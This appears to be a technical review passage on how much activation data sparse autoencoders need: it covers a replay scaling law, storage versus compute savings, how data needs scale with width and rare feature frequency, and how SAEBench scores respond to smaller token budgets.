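EV = 0.760 − 0.328 D^(−0.486) − 0.440 N_eff^(−0.477), with R\* = 103.3 D^(−0.526).

The ceiling for an SAE with unlimited width and data at this layer and sparsity is 0.760. The first subtracted term is the penalty for too few latents, and the second is for too little data. R\* is about 24 at a width of 16k and falls to 8 at 128k, so wider SAEs benefit less from replay. The fit was clearly worse with one R\* for all widths.

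The published coefficients come without units. Judging by the results, they make sense only if D is in thousands and the activation counts are in millions. With raw counts, the law would predict an explained variance of about 0.757 for the example below, well above 0.720, the highest value in the 96 runs.

Take a 16k SAE with 20 million unique activations and 1.28 billion presentations. It makes 64 passes, so R is 63. With D = 16, R\* is 24.0, and the effective count is

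20 × [1 + 24.0 × (1 − e^(−63/24.0))] ≈ 466 million.

The width penalty is 0.328 × 16^(−0.486) = 0.085 and the data penalty is 0.440 × 466^(−0.477) = 0.023. Subtracting both from 0.760 gives a predicted score of 0.651. The real SAE was on a plateau, within 0.005 of the best score of 0.653, so it scored between 0.648 and 0.653.

In this example, a repeated activation is worth, on average, only 35 percent of a fresh one. The plateau appears anyway because the data penalty shrinks slowly at this scale. The penalty falls only from 0.023 with 466 million effective activations to 0.014 with 1.28 billion fresh ones. Replay looks nearly as good as fresh data here mostly because additional fresh data helps little, at least by this measure.

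That difference of 0.009 is still larger than the tolerance of 0.005, so the law predicts that the plateau begins at 40 million activations, whereas in the experiment it began at 20 million. The law's typical error over the grid is 0.0048, almost as large as the tolerance, so it gives only a rough estimate of where the plateau begins. The fitted and observed plateaus agreed in six of the twelve groups, and in the other six the fitted plateau began one size higher.

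Koriagin and colleagues also tested the law on runs left out of the fit. It predicted the middle budget with a typical error of 0.0031 when fitted to the smallest and largest. When fitted to the three narrower widths, it predicted the 128k SAEs well at 1.28 billion presentations but less accurately at smaller budgets, where those SAEs were undertrained. The curve's shape also closely matched the other layers and models once the team refitted its height, but those tests all used one width, so they don't show that the coefficients for width carry over.

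### Warnings from language-model training

Muennighoff and colleagues fitted an R\* of about 15 and found that training on the same text for up to four passes was nearly as good as training on fresh text. Later work on language models suggests the formula may be unreliable outside the range of data it was fitted to.

R\* may depend on the size of the stored set. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved for a form of linear regression that the number of useful passes grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, and they saw the same trend when training language models. In the SAE law, R\* depends only on width. If SAEs follow the same trend, the law will underestimate the benefit of replay for large stored sets and overestimate it for small ones.

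The formula also cannot represent harm from repetition, because the effective count never falls as repeats increase. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated language-model runs with a single pass over the same text. In about a quarter of the repeated runs, the extra training made the model worse, leaving it with a higher loss than the single pass. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) accounts for this by adding an overfitting penalty that grows with repetition, while still giving repeated tokens some value. An SAE with 32 active latents per token probably has less room to memorise its data than a language model does, but the fact that 64 passes were safe doesn't establish that 500 would be.

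The order of the repeats matters too. Chai and Xiong found that going through one portion of the data several times before moving to the next raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the same repeats over the whole run. This mistake is easy to make with activations because a stored set of several hundred gibibytes may not fit in memory, and it is convenient to load one file and use it repeatedly. By analogy, each pass of SAE training should cover the entire set in a new order.

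### Storage falls further than compute

Replay leaves the number of SAE updates unchanged, so it saves less compute than storage. The table compares a single pass over 1.28 billion fresh activations with replay of the smallest set on the plateau, using the per-activation figures given earlier for layer 15 of Llama. Compute is in units of 10¹⁸ operations.

| Width | Compute, all fresh | Compute, with replay | Compute saving | Storage saving |
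|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 10.0 | 1.2 | 8.5-fold | 64-fold |
| 32k | 11.0 | 2.3 | 4.7-fold | 32-fold |
| 64k | 13.1 | 4.7 | 2.8-fold | 16-fold |
| 128k | 17.2 | 9.4 | 1.8-fold | 8-fold |

For the 16k SAE, producing 20 million activations takes 0.14 × 10¹⁸ operations and training on 1.28 billion presentations takes 1.03 × 10¹⁸, so most of the remaining compute is training. Even unlimited passes would reduce compute by at most 9.7-fold at 16k and 2.1-fold at 128k. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, replay would shorten the 16k run from about five and a half hours to 40 minutes, and the 128k run from about nine and a half hours to just over five.

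Sparse kernels reduce training compute, which makes replay more worthwhile. If they cut that compute to a sixth, the savings from replay rise to about 29-fold at 16k and 4-fold at 128k.

Given these figures, storing more than the minimum also seems worthwhile. For the 16k SAE, storing 40 million activations instead of 20 million doubles the disk space but reduces the compute saving only from 8.5-fold to 7.6-fold. For the 128k SAE, doubling the set to 320 million reduces the saving from 1.8-fold to 1.6-fold.

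A researcher who is short of disk space can also compress the stored activations. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) trained SAEs on compressed activations from GPT-2 small and counted how many latents from the uncompressed run reappeared. When only the random seed changed, 23 percent reappeared. When the numbers were stored in 4 bits, with one scale for each activation, 16 percent did. A few very large entries in the activation vector use up most of the available range. When Yeung first standardised each entry by its own mean and standard deviation, about 38 percent of latents reappeared, compared with 61 percent for 16-bit storage, which takes four times the disk space.

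### What the plateau can miss

Other measures of an SAE level off at different stored set sizes than explained variance does. Koriagin and colleagues also evaluated 24 of their SAEs on sparse probing, automated interpretability and feature absorption. Automated interpretability measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where it will activate. Feature absorption occurs when a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some cases because more specific latents activate instead. For each measure, the table gives the smallest stored set that came close to the best score at 640 million presentations.

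| Measure | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 20 million | 40 million | 80 million |
| Squared reconstruction error | 80 million | 80 million | 80 million |
| Automated interpretability | 40 million | 160 million | 160 million |
| Sparse probing | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| Feature absorption | 80 million | 40 million | 80 million |

The gap between the top two rows comes mainly from the definition of "close". Explained variance had to be within 0.005 of the best, while the other measures had to be within 5 percent of the range between their worst and best scores. Automated interpretability did keep improving slightly after explained variance levelled off. Absorption doesn't give a clear minimum, because at 32k and 64k it tended to get worse with more varied data.

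None of these tests checks whether the same latents would appear in a second SAE. Yeung provides some evidence by comparing pairs of GPT-2 SAEs trained with different seeds. After about 98 million presentations, or five passes over 20 million stored activations, 33.3 percent of latents in one SAE had a close match in the other. With fresh text instead of replay, the figure was 33.4 percent. Going from 33 million to 328 million presentations of the stored activations raised agreement from 23.0 to 42.3 percent, so longer training made the SAEs more reproducible without any new data. Ghosh and colleagues found that their SAEs became more reproducible with more unique activations, but they did not test replay.

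Yeung counted only latents that were active on more than one token in a thousand, about 40 percent of the dictionary. A small stored set is most likely to have too few examples of rare features, and missing those features barely changes explained variance. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million and accounts for a tenth of the variance on those tokens. Missing it would lower explained variance by about 0.0000001. An SAE could miss 50,000 such features, three times the number of latents in a 16k SAE, before its explained variance fell by more than the 0.005 tolerance.

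After 64 passes over 20 million activations, the optimiser has processed tokens with that feature about 1,280 times, but they are repeats of the same 20 or so tokens. That is far fewer than the 125 in the averaging estimate given earlier. A researcher who wants rare features should therefore set U by how often those features occur, even if that puts U well above the plateau.

### Running a pilot sweep

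Koriagin and colleagues recommend estimating the plateau from a pilot sweep or the fitted law, then replaying the smallest set of activations that reaches it. The sweep is safer for a new model or a new kind of text. The steps below add some precautions to their method.

1. Fix the layer, text source, width, sparsity and SAE type. A plateau measured with one combination may not hold for another.
2. Choose enough presentations that doubling them would hardly improve explained variance. In the Llama grid, 640 million was enough for a 16k SAE and 128 million was not.
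3. Collect the largest set the sweep will use, then draw random subsets of a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of its size. This way the whole sweep needs only one round of forward passes. Hold out about a million activations from other documents for testing.
4. Train one SAE on each set with the same number of presentations. Give every run a complete learning-rate schedule and reshuffle the whole set on each pass. Watch the held-out score for signs that further passes are making it worse.
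5. Find the smallest set whose explained variance is within the tolerance of the best. If only the largest set qualifies, the curve has not levelled off and the sweep needs more data.
6. Train again with a second seed at that size and the next one up. Compare the latents as well as the scores, and include whatever measure the study depends on.
7. Use the larger of the two sizes for the final run if there is room on disk, and replay it until the SAE has had its full number of presentations.

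For a 16k SAE on layer 15 of Llama, a sweep over sets of 10 to 160 million activations, with 640 million presentations per set, would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, or two hours on an H100, not counting repeat runs. A final run of 1.28 billion presentations, reusing activations from the sweep, would bring the total to 4.7 × 10¹⁸, less than half the operations of a single run on fresh activations.

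At 128k, the same approach would take about 37 × 10¹⁸ operations for four runs of 1.28 billion presentations each, on sets of 80 to 640 million activations. This is more than twice as much as one run on fresh data, and makes sense only if disk space is the main constraint or the result will guide many later runs. Otherwise the researcher can do the sweep at 16k and multiply the resulting set size by eight. On the Llama grid this would have given exactly the right figure, 160 million, but the grid covers only one layer of one model.

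## How the data requirement grows with the number of features

The number of distinct activations an SAE needs grows roughly in proportion to its width, but the number of tokens it must train on before it stops improving grows more slowly. Multiplying a 16k result by eight to get a 128k budget is therefore roughly right for distinct activations but too high for training tokens. Neither count measures how many of the language model's features the latents have captured, and the rarest features can need much more data than either count suggests.

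### Training until the error stops falling

Gao and colleagues made the first measurement of this kind in 2024. They trained TopK SAEs of different widths until the reconstruction error had almost stopped falling, then compared how many tokens each had used. The number grew roughly as D^0.6 for GPT-2 small and D^0.65 for GPT-4, where D is the width. With an exponent of 0.65, doubling the width requires 57 percent more tokens. In one sweep, SAEs with 2,048 latents converged after about a billion tokens, while those with 65,536 took between 2.0 and 7.9 billion, depending on the learning rate. The exponents are approximate because the team tested only widely spaced learning rates and individual fits were noisy, especially for GPT-4.

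The learning rate may account for much of the growth. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate at which training converged was proportional to 1/√D. Their optimiser, Adam, moves each parameter by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, so covering the same distance at the lower rate would take about √D times as many steps. That alone would give an exponent of 0.5. If this explanation is right, the measured exponents mostly reflect how fast the optimiser can safely move the parameters, and are little evidence of how much information the SAE needs.

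Growth slower than width can't continue forever. If every token activates k latents, then N tokens give each latent an average of Nk/D occurrences to learn from. When N grows as D^0.65 and k stays fixed, this average shrinks as D^(−0.35), or by about a fifth with each doubling of width. Gao and colleagues point out that it would eventually approach zero. (They note one technicality: an infinitely wide TopK SAE with their starting weights would already be optimal before training, so an exponent very slightly below 1 could last. They doubt that this matters at realistic widths.)

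The largest SAE in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens, but the team ran out of compute before it converged. Extrapolating from the 65,536-latent results at the growth rate measured for GPT-4, it would have needed between 70 and 290 billion tokens to converge. Latents that predicted the labels in the paper's 61 classification tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, so a run stopped at 5 billion would have appeared to fail that test.

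### Splitting compute between latents and training

Most teams have a fixed amount of compute, so they must choose between a wider SAE and a longer training run. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) treats this as the same problem as choosing a language model's size. Anthropic's team varied the number of latents and training steps for SAEs on a small four-layer model and looked for the pair with the lowest loss at each level of compute.

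*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. As compute grew, the best numbers of latents and training steps followed approximate power laws, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster. Each activation was used once, so compute was proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data. If the best number of latents, D, grows as C^a, where C is compute, then the best number of tokens grows as C^(1−a), or as D^((1−a)/a). With a equal to 0.55, for illustration, the exponent on D would be 0.82. Compute-optimal training therefore also gives each latent less data as SAEs get wider.

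The lowest loss for a given amount of compute may not be the right target. Gao and colleagues argue that researchers want an SAE's latents, whereas users of a language model want only its predictions. A wider SAE can reach a lower error more easily even if its latents are poorly trained. They suggest a token budget somewhere between the compute-optimal one and full convergence. The loss can also be a poor guide when choosing between more latents and longer training. Anthropic found that in some cases, halving the number of latents and training for twice as long changed the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty by less than 1 percent, but cut the number of active latents by 30 percent.

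Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Sonnet's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and each SAE explained at least 65 percent of the variance. They counted a latent as dead if it was not active on any token in a sample of 10 million.

| Latents | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
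| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

The widest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Dividing a token budget by the total number of latents in such an SAE therefore underestimates how much data each live latent received.

Changes to the training method can also reduce the number of dead latents. In Gao and colleagues' tests without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents were dead, compared with only 7 percent in their 16-million-latent SAE. They started each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and added a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Some latents counted as dead may work but represent rare features. A latent that is active on one token in 100 million has a 90 percent chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million.

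### Why one exponent is 0.65 and the other is about 1

In the replay experiments on Llama, the smallest set of distinct activations on the plateau doubled each time the width doubled. This is consistent with the lower exponents because Gao and colleagues counted the presentations needed for convergence, while Koriagin and colleagues fixed the number of presentations and counted the distinct activations among them. The table shows how much the two rules differ.

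| Increase in width | Presentations, D^0.6 | Presentations, D^0.65 | Distinct activations, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 2-fold |
| 8-fold | 3.5-fold | 3.9-fold | 8-fold |
| 64-fold | 12-fold | 15-fold | 64-fold |

Wider SAEs also needed more presentations in Koriagin and colleagues' runs. Doubling the presentations from 640 million to 1.28 billion barely helped the 16k and 32k SAEs, but it raised the best explained variance by 0.0035 at 64k and by 0.0087 at 128k.

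The linear result amounts to a fixed amount of data per latent. With k latents active on each activation, U distinct activations contain Uk occurrences to divide among D latents. For the 16k SAE, 20 million activations with 32 active latents each give an average of

Uk/D = 20,000,000 × 32 / 16,384 ≈ 39,000

occurrences per latent. The average is the same at 32k, 64k and 128k, because U and D double together. It hides a large spread, since a few latents are active on a large share of tokens and many are active on very few. Nor does it establish that a less sparse SAE needs fewer activations. All the runs in this grid had k equal to 32, so they fit a rule of about 1,220 activations per latent, whatever the sparsity, just as well.

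The evidence for an exponent of exactly 1 is weaker than the neat doubling makes it look, because the tested set sizes were a factor of two apart. The 16k SAE fell short of the plateau with 10 million activations and reached it with 20 million, while the 128k SAE fell short with 80 million and reached it with 160 million. The true requirement could therefore have grown anywhere from 4-fold to 16-fold over an 8-fold increase in width, which allows exponents from 0.67 to 1.33. The estimated exponent also depends on the tolerance. At 640 million presentations, allowing a shortfall of 0.010 in explained variance instead of 0.005 made the required set only twice as large at 128k as at 16k, though the 128k SAE was undertrained at that budget. Proportional growth is a sensible planning assumption, mainly because it is safer than assuming a lower exponent.

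Gemma Scope shows how much the choice of rule matters. Its SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens at widths up to 16k, 8 billion from 32k to 524k, and 16 billion at a million latents. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) calculates that if 4 billion was right for the 16k SAEs, the GPT-4 exponent implies about 60 billion at a million latents, roughly four times what the widest SAEs received. Scaling up the 16k plateau from Llama in proportion to width gives only 1.28 billion distinct activations, and Gemma Scope used more than twelve times as many. The million-latent SAEs may therefore have had too little training but, at least for reconstruction, more than enough distinct activations. The comparison mixes models and SAE types, but it suggests that a second pass over the stored activations might have helped more than collecting new ones.

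The two rules also give a rough estimate of the width beyond which presentations can no longer grow more slowly than width. Suppose a 16k SAE needs 640 million presentations of 20 million distinct activations, or 32 passes. If presentations grow as D^0.65 and distinct activations as D, the number of passes falls as D^(−0.35) and reaches one at about 330 million latents, when both requirements are about 400 billion activations. Beyond that width, presentations would also have to grow in proportion to width, because each distinct activation must be presented at least once. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but 330 million latents is ten times the width of the largest Sonnet SAE, so the lower exponents could hold at every width discussed here.

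### Which concepts get a latent

Reconstruction results don't distinguish between latents. Templeton and colleagues instead tested which concepts had their own latent. They gave Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

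Many concepts that Sonnet had clearly learned had no such latent. It could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs, even in the SAE with 34 million latents.

How often a concept appears in text was the main predictor of whether an SAE had a latent for it. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Common concepts almost always had a latent, and very rare ones almost never did. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. That is slightly rarer than one token in a million for the narrowest SAE and slightly rarer than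 one in 12 million for the widest. After the team rescaled frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent nearly coincided for the three SAEs.

If the pattern continues, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have one specific to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues also conclude that if a feature must appear a fixed number of times for an SAE to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Their reasoning leads to the same exponent as the replay experiments.

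The frequencies are approximate because searching for a name produces false matches, most obviously for the element lead. The SAE's training text also resembled Sonnet's, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. Some rare concepts may therefore lack a latent because Sonnet never formed a clear direction for them, in which case no amount of SAE data would help. This is unlikely to be why some boroughs lacked a latent, since Sonnet could list every borough.

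An SAE with no latent for a concept can still represent it through a combination of other latents. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and a latent for places in New York State together identify New York City. However, someone who wants to monitor a single concept will have a harder time finding such a combination than a dedicated latent.

### When one feature takes many latents

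Some of the latents in a larger SAE divide up concepts that a smaller SAE already represents, and others represent new concepts. The smallest Sonnet SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. The larger two also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest. An estimate of data per feature therefore depends on how many of the added latents go to concepts that a smaller SAE had already found.

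Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of dividing up a fixed supply. Suppose that feature i is active on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and that mᵢ latents represent it. If each latent serves only one feature, and different features occupy perpendicular directions, the total loss is

Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(mᵢ), with Σᵢ mᵢ = D,

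where Lᵢ(mᵢ) is the loss on feature i when mᵢ latents represent it. An ideal SAE divides its D latents to make this sum as small as possible.

In the simplest case, each feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, so one latent captures it completely. An SAE with D latents then does best by giving one to each of the D most frequent features. A wider SAE therefore adds features in order of frequency, which matches the pattern in Sonnet. If frequencies follow a power law, with pᵢ proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the loss falls as D^(−α), much like the power laws researchers observe in practice.

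Features that vary over several dimensions, which Michaud and colleagues call feature manifolds, can change this. One example is the ring of months in Mistral-7B. Michaud and colleagues trained small ReLU SAEs on points around a circle, and the loss kept falling slightly as latents were added, until dozens represented the circle. If a common feature behaves this way, adding another latent for it may reduce the total loss more than adding the first latent for a rare feature.

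Suppose the loss on such a feature falls as m^(−β). If all features follow this curve, the outcome depends on whether β is larger than α:

- When β is larger, the benefit of further latents for a common feature runs out quickly. The number of features found grows in proportion to width.
- When β is smaller, common features keep taking latents. The number of features found grows only as D^((1+β)/(1+α)).

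If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, finding ten times as many features would take about 23 times as many latents and, by the proportional rule, about 23 times as many distinct activations.

A single feature can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE in which only the most common feature was a manifold, α was 0.5 and β was much smaller. With 100 million latents, it found just 3 million features. When the manifold already has m latents, adding another reduces the loss by about p₁βm^(−1−β). Giving a latent to the i-th feature reduces the loss by pᵢ, which is p₁i^(−1.5). With β at 0.1 and 100 million latents, these reductions are equal when about 3.3 million features have a latent, and the other 97 million latents go to the manifold.

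It is uncertain whether this happens in real SAEs, and some evidence suggests it may not. Real features vary in strength as well as direction, whereas points on a circle all have the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues added variation in strength to their artificial data, SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. Heavy subdivision of a feature should also produce near-duplicate directions, so they looked for these in Gemma Scope. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they examined closely, that neighbour was always a dead latent.

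Another clue is how often Gemma Scope latents activate. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most active latent, frequency falls with rank as a power law with an exponent of −0.74 in an SAE with 16k latents and −0.57 in one with 32k. Michaud and colleagues infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 from these exponents, but in their formula the exponent is −(1+α), which makes α −0.26 and −0.43. A negative α is always smaller than β, so this reading favours the case in which the number of features learned grows as fast as the width. However, latent frequencies are a poor guide to feature frequencies, because an SAE can split one feature into several rare latents.

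### What the rare tail costs

The data needed to learn rare features follows from how quickly feature frequencies fall. Rank the features from most to least common, and suppose the i-th is active on a fraction

pᵢ = c / i^s

of tokens, where c is a constant and s is the steepness of the decline. (In the notation above, s is 1 + α.) In U activations, the F-th feature occurs about p_F U times. If learning a feature takes m occurrences, learning the F most common ones takes

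U = m / p_F = m F^s / c

activations. The rarest feature on the list sets the budget. Doubling F multiplies the budget by 2^s, which is 1.7 when s is 0.75, 2 when s is 1 and 2.8 when s is 1.5.

Setting s = 1 gives Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the n-th most frequent item occurs 1/n times as often as the most frequent. Templeton and colleagues suggest that Zipf's law may explain their threshold. If c is also 1, the millionth feature is active on one token in a million and the 12-millionth on one in 12 million, which is close to what they observed.

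In the table, the steepness varies, but the millionth feature always occurs on one token in a million. The table uses 125 occurrences per feature, the optimistic figure from the earlier averaging estimate.

| Features to learn | s = 0.75 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 125 million | 125 million | 125 million |
| 10 million | 700 million | 1.25 billion | 4 billion |
| 100 million | 4 billion | 12.5 billion | 125 billion |
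| 1 billion | 22 billion | 125 billion | 4 trillion |

The three assumptions give the same answer for a million features by construction. For a billion features, their answers differ by a factor of nearly 180, so an estimate for very wide SAEs depends mostly on a number that nobody knows well. Clustering within documents would raise all the figures.

Ordinary text is an inefficient source of rare features. In the 125 billion activations that cover a billion features under Zipf's law, the thousandth most common feature would occur 125 million times, a million times more often than necessary.

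SAE training would still take far more compute than collecting the activations. For layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, producing 125 billion activations takes about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, or 20 days on one H100 at the rate used earlier, and storing them takes about a petabyte. One training pass of a billion-latent SAE over that data would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 10²⁴ with ideal sparse kernels. By comparison, Meta trained the language model itself on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes an estimated 7 × 10²³ operations. Under Zipf's law, the number of activations and the compute per activation both grow in proportion to the number of features, so training compute grows with the square of the number of features.

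Templeton and colleagues similarly thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features, and that extracting them all from every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. They called for SAEs that need less compute and for methods that can learn rare features from less data.

Real feature frequencies may not follow a power law. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of latent frequency had a roughly bell-shaped distribution. If features follow that pattern, the data requirement rises steeply as coverage extends to the rarest ones. For example, if one standard deviation were a factor of ten, covering 84 percent of features would take ten times as much data as covering 50 percent, and covering 98 percent would take 100 times as much. But they counted activations over only 15 million tokens, and their training method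 revived latents that had been inactive for 10 million. Latents much rarer than one token in 10 million would hardly appear in such a count, so it provides little evidence about the rarest features, which affect the data requirement most.

### Width and activation length

Larger language models usually have longer activations, and researchers often train wider SAEs on them, so the activation length d and the SAE's width D often increase together. Each experiment above compares SAEs of different widths on the same model, so it measures the effect of D. No study here isolates the effect of d on the number of activations needed.

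The closest evidence comes from models of different overall sizes. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 32 active latents on a series of models built like GPT-4. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and for larger models the error also fell more slowly as the SAE got wider. If a larger model needed four times as many latents, the rules above would imply 2.5 times as many presentations and four times as many distinct activations. But the larger models also had more training compute and probably represented more features, so their longer activations may not be why they needed more latents.

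Koriagin and colleagues' tests on Qwen3 suggest the same thing. At a width of 32k, the highest explained variance was 0.796 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.743 for the 8-billion-parameter model. They used only one width, so the comparison doesn't show whether the larger model would need a different number of activations per latent. Ghosh and colleagues also used three models with different activation lengths, but the models came from different families and differed in many other ways.

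Gao and colleagues found that SAEs on earlier layers of GPT-2 small took noticeably more tokens to converge, even though activations have 768 entries at every layer, which suggests that d cannot be the whole explanation. Theory doesn't settle the role of d either, because the guarantee for reconstruction error requires data in proportion to dD, while the equation-counting threshold for recovering directions hardly depends on d when few directions are active.

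A cleaner experiment would train several language models on the same text, varying only the activation length, and repeat the replay sweep on each model at several SAE widths. Until someone does this, a researcher moving to a larger model can start with the same number of activations per latent but should check it with a new sweep.

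## What a smaller token budget does to feature quality

In an October 2026 study, Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on 5 million reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference but shared few latents with it. Across a range of benchmarks, most scores stayed close to the reference.

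The experiment covered layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 of Pythia-160M and layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, with four types of SAE: ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Different widths and sparsities brought the number of configurations to 60, and Ghosh and colleagues trained each one at all four budgets. For the smaller budgets they kept a random 1, 5 or 10 percent of the activations that a stream of web text produced. (In a parallel set of runs they picked activations for diversity instead.)

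### How the benchmark scores responded

The scores come from SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests for SAEs. The table gives them for one configuration, a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents, about 80 of them active per token. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | 5M | 25M | 50M | 500M | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 | – |
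| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 | 0.035 |
| Freedom from absorption | 0.947 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.907 | – |
| AutoInterp | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.821 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.356 | 0.354 | 0.03–0.09 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.04–0.08 |
| RAVEL | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.573 | 0.004 |
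| Unlearning | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.065 | – |

The last column comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which ran each test five times on a single Gemma Scope SAE for the same layer. If the five scores have a standard deviation of s, two single scores must differ by about 3.9s before evaluation noise becomes an unlikely explanation. The ranges for SCR and TPP are approximate because the two studies removed different numbers of latents. Of the five tests with a threshold, only RAVEL separates the 5-million SAE from the reference, and RAVEL's lowest score is at 25 million.

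Loss recovered measures how well the SAE reconstructs activations. The researcher replaces the real activation with the SAE's output and places the model's next-token loss on a scale where 0 is the loss with the activation set to zero and 1 is the loss of the intact model. The 5-million SAE scores 0.979 and the reference scores 0.987, so the 5-million SAE leaves about 60 percent more of the loss unrecovered than the reference does. The 50-million SAE leaves about 15 percent more than the reference.

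The sparse-probing scores, which measure how well a single latent predicts a label, rise and fall by more than the test's noise, which suggests chance differences between individual SAEs. Averaged over the twelve ReLU configurations on Gemma, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.018 below the reference, and those trained on 50 million scored 0.004 below. The four BatchTopK configurations showed the opposite trend, but not reliably.

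More data made feature absorption worse in the ReLU SAEs. On Gemma, the SAEs trained on 500 million tokens scored 0.098 lower than those trained on 5 million, and in one configuration with 65,536 latents the score fell with every increase in data, from 0.707 to 0.564. Absorption can occur only once the SAE has learned a specific latent that fires in place of a general one, so the good scores at 5 million tokens may only mean that the SAEs had not yet learned many specific latents.

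On AutoInterp, SAEBench's test of automated interpretability, Gemma SAEs trained on 5 million activations scored 0.020 (ReLU) and 0.032 (BatchTopK) below the reference, and the gap had almost closed at 50 million. The effect was larger on Pythia, where all 24 configurations scored higher with 500 million activations than with 5 million, and the BatchTopK SAEs gained 0.07 to 0.09. Sparsity may account for part of that gain, because those BatchTopK SAEs activated more latents than intended, especially at small budgets. One with a target of 80 latents per token averaged 352 after 5 million activations and 268 after 500 million.

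SCR starts with a probe trained on examples in which two concepts always occur together, such as a profession and a gender. The researcher removes the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. The score fell for several SAEs as the amount of data grew. It dropped from 0.379 to 0.231 for a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma with 65,536 latents, and from 0.189 to −0.184 for a BatchTopK SAE on Pythia. Chanin found that SCR can also decline during ordinary training at this same layer, and on synthetic data a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained ones, so these drops don't show that less data gives better latents.

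In TPP, the researcher removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one class and checks whether the probes for other classes still work. Ghosh and colleagues describe this score as remarkably insensitive to the token budget. But the ReLU SAEs on Gemma mostly scored between 0.01 and 0.03, below the test's margin of error, so the test could easily miss a real effect. Chanin found almost no correlation between TPP at its usual setting and the true quality of synthetic dictionaries, and recommends dropping both TPP and SCR.

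The RAVEL and unlearning evaluations test interventions on an SAE's latents. In RAVEL, changing some latents should alter one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without disturbing others, such as its language. The average RAVEL score of BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma rose by 0.024 as training data increased from 5 to 500 million activations, with no clear change beyond 25 million. In the unlearning test, suppressing the latents for a subject should remove the model's knowledge of it and leave other knowledge intact. More data had an erratic effect on unlearning scores, which rose from 0.043 to 0.308 for one JumpReLU SAE but fell from 0.154 to 0.030 for a ReLU SAE.

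Random variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each, and a different variant scored best on single-latent probing with each seed. Ghosh and colleagues trained only one SAE per configuration and budget, so only averages over many configurations can separate an effect of the budget from chance. A flat curve may mean that 5 million activations are enough, or that the test is too coarse to detect the loss in quality. A newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, can detect differences of 0.004 and would be better for repeating this experiment.

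### Which latents reappear

To compare the latents themselves, Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in a small-budget SAE with exactly one latent in the reference. Suppose that SAE A and SAE B have three latents each, and that their decoder directions have these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

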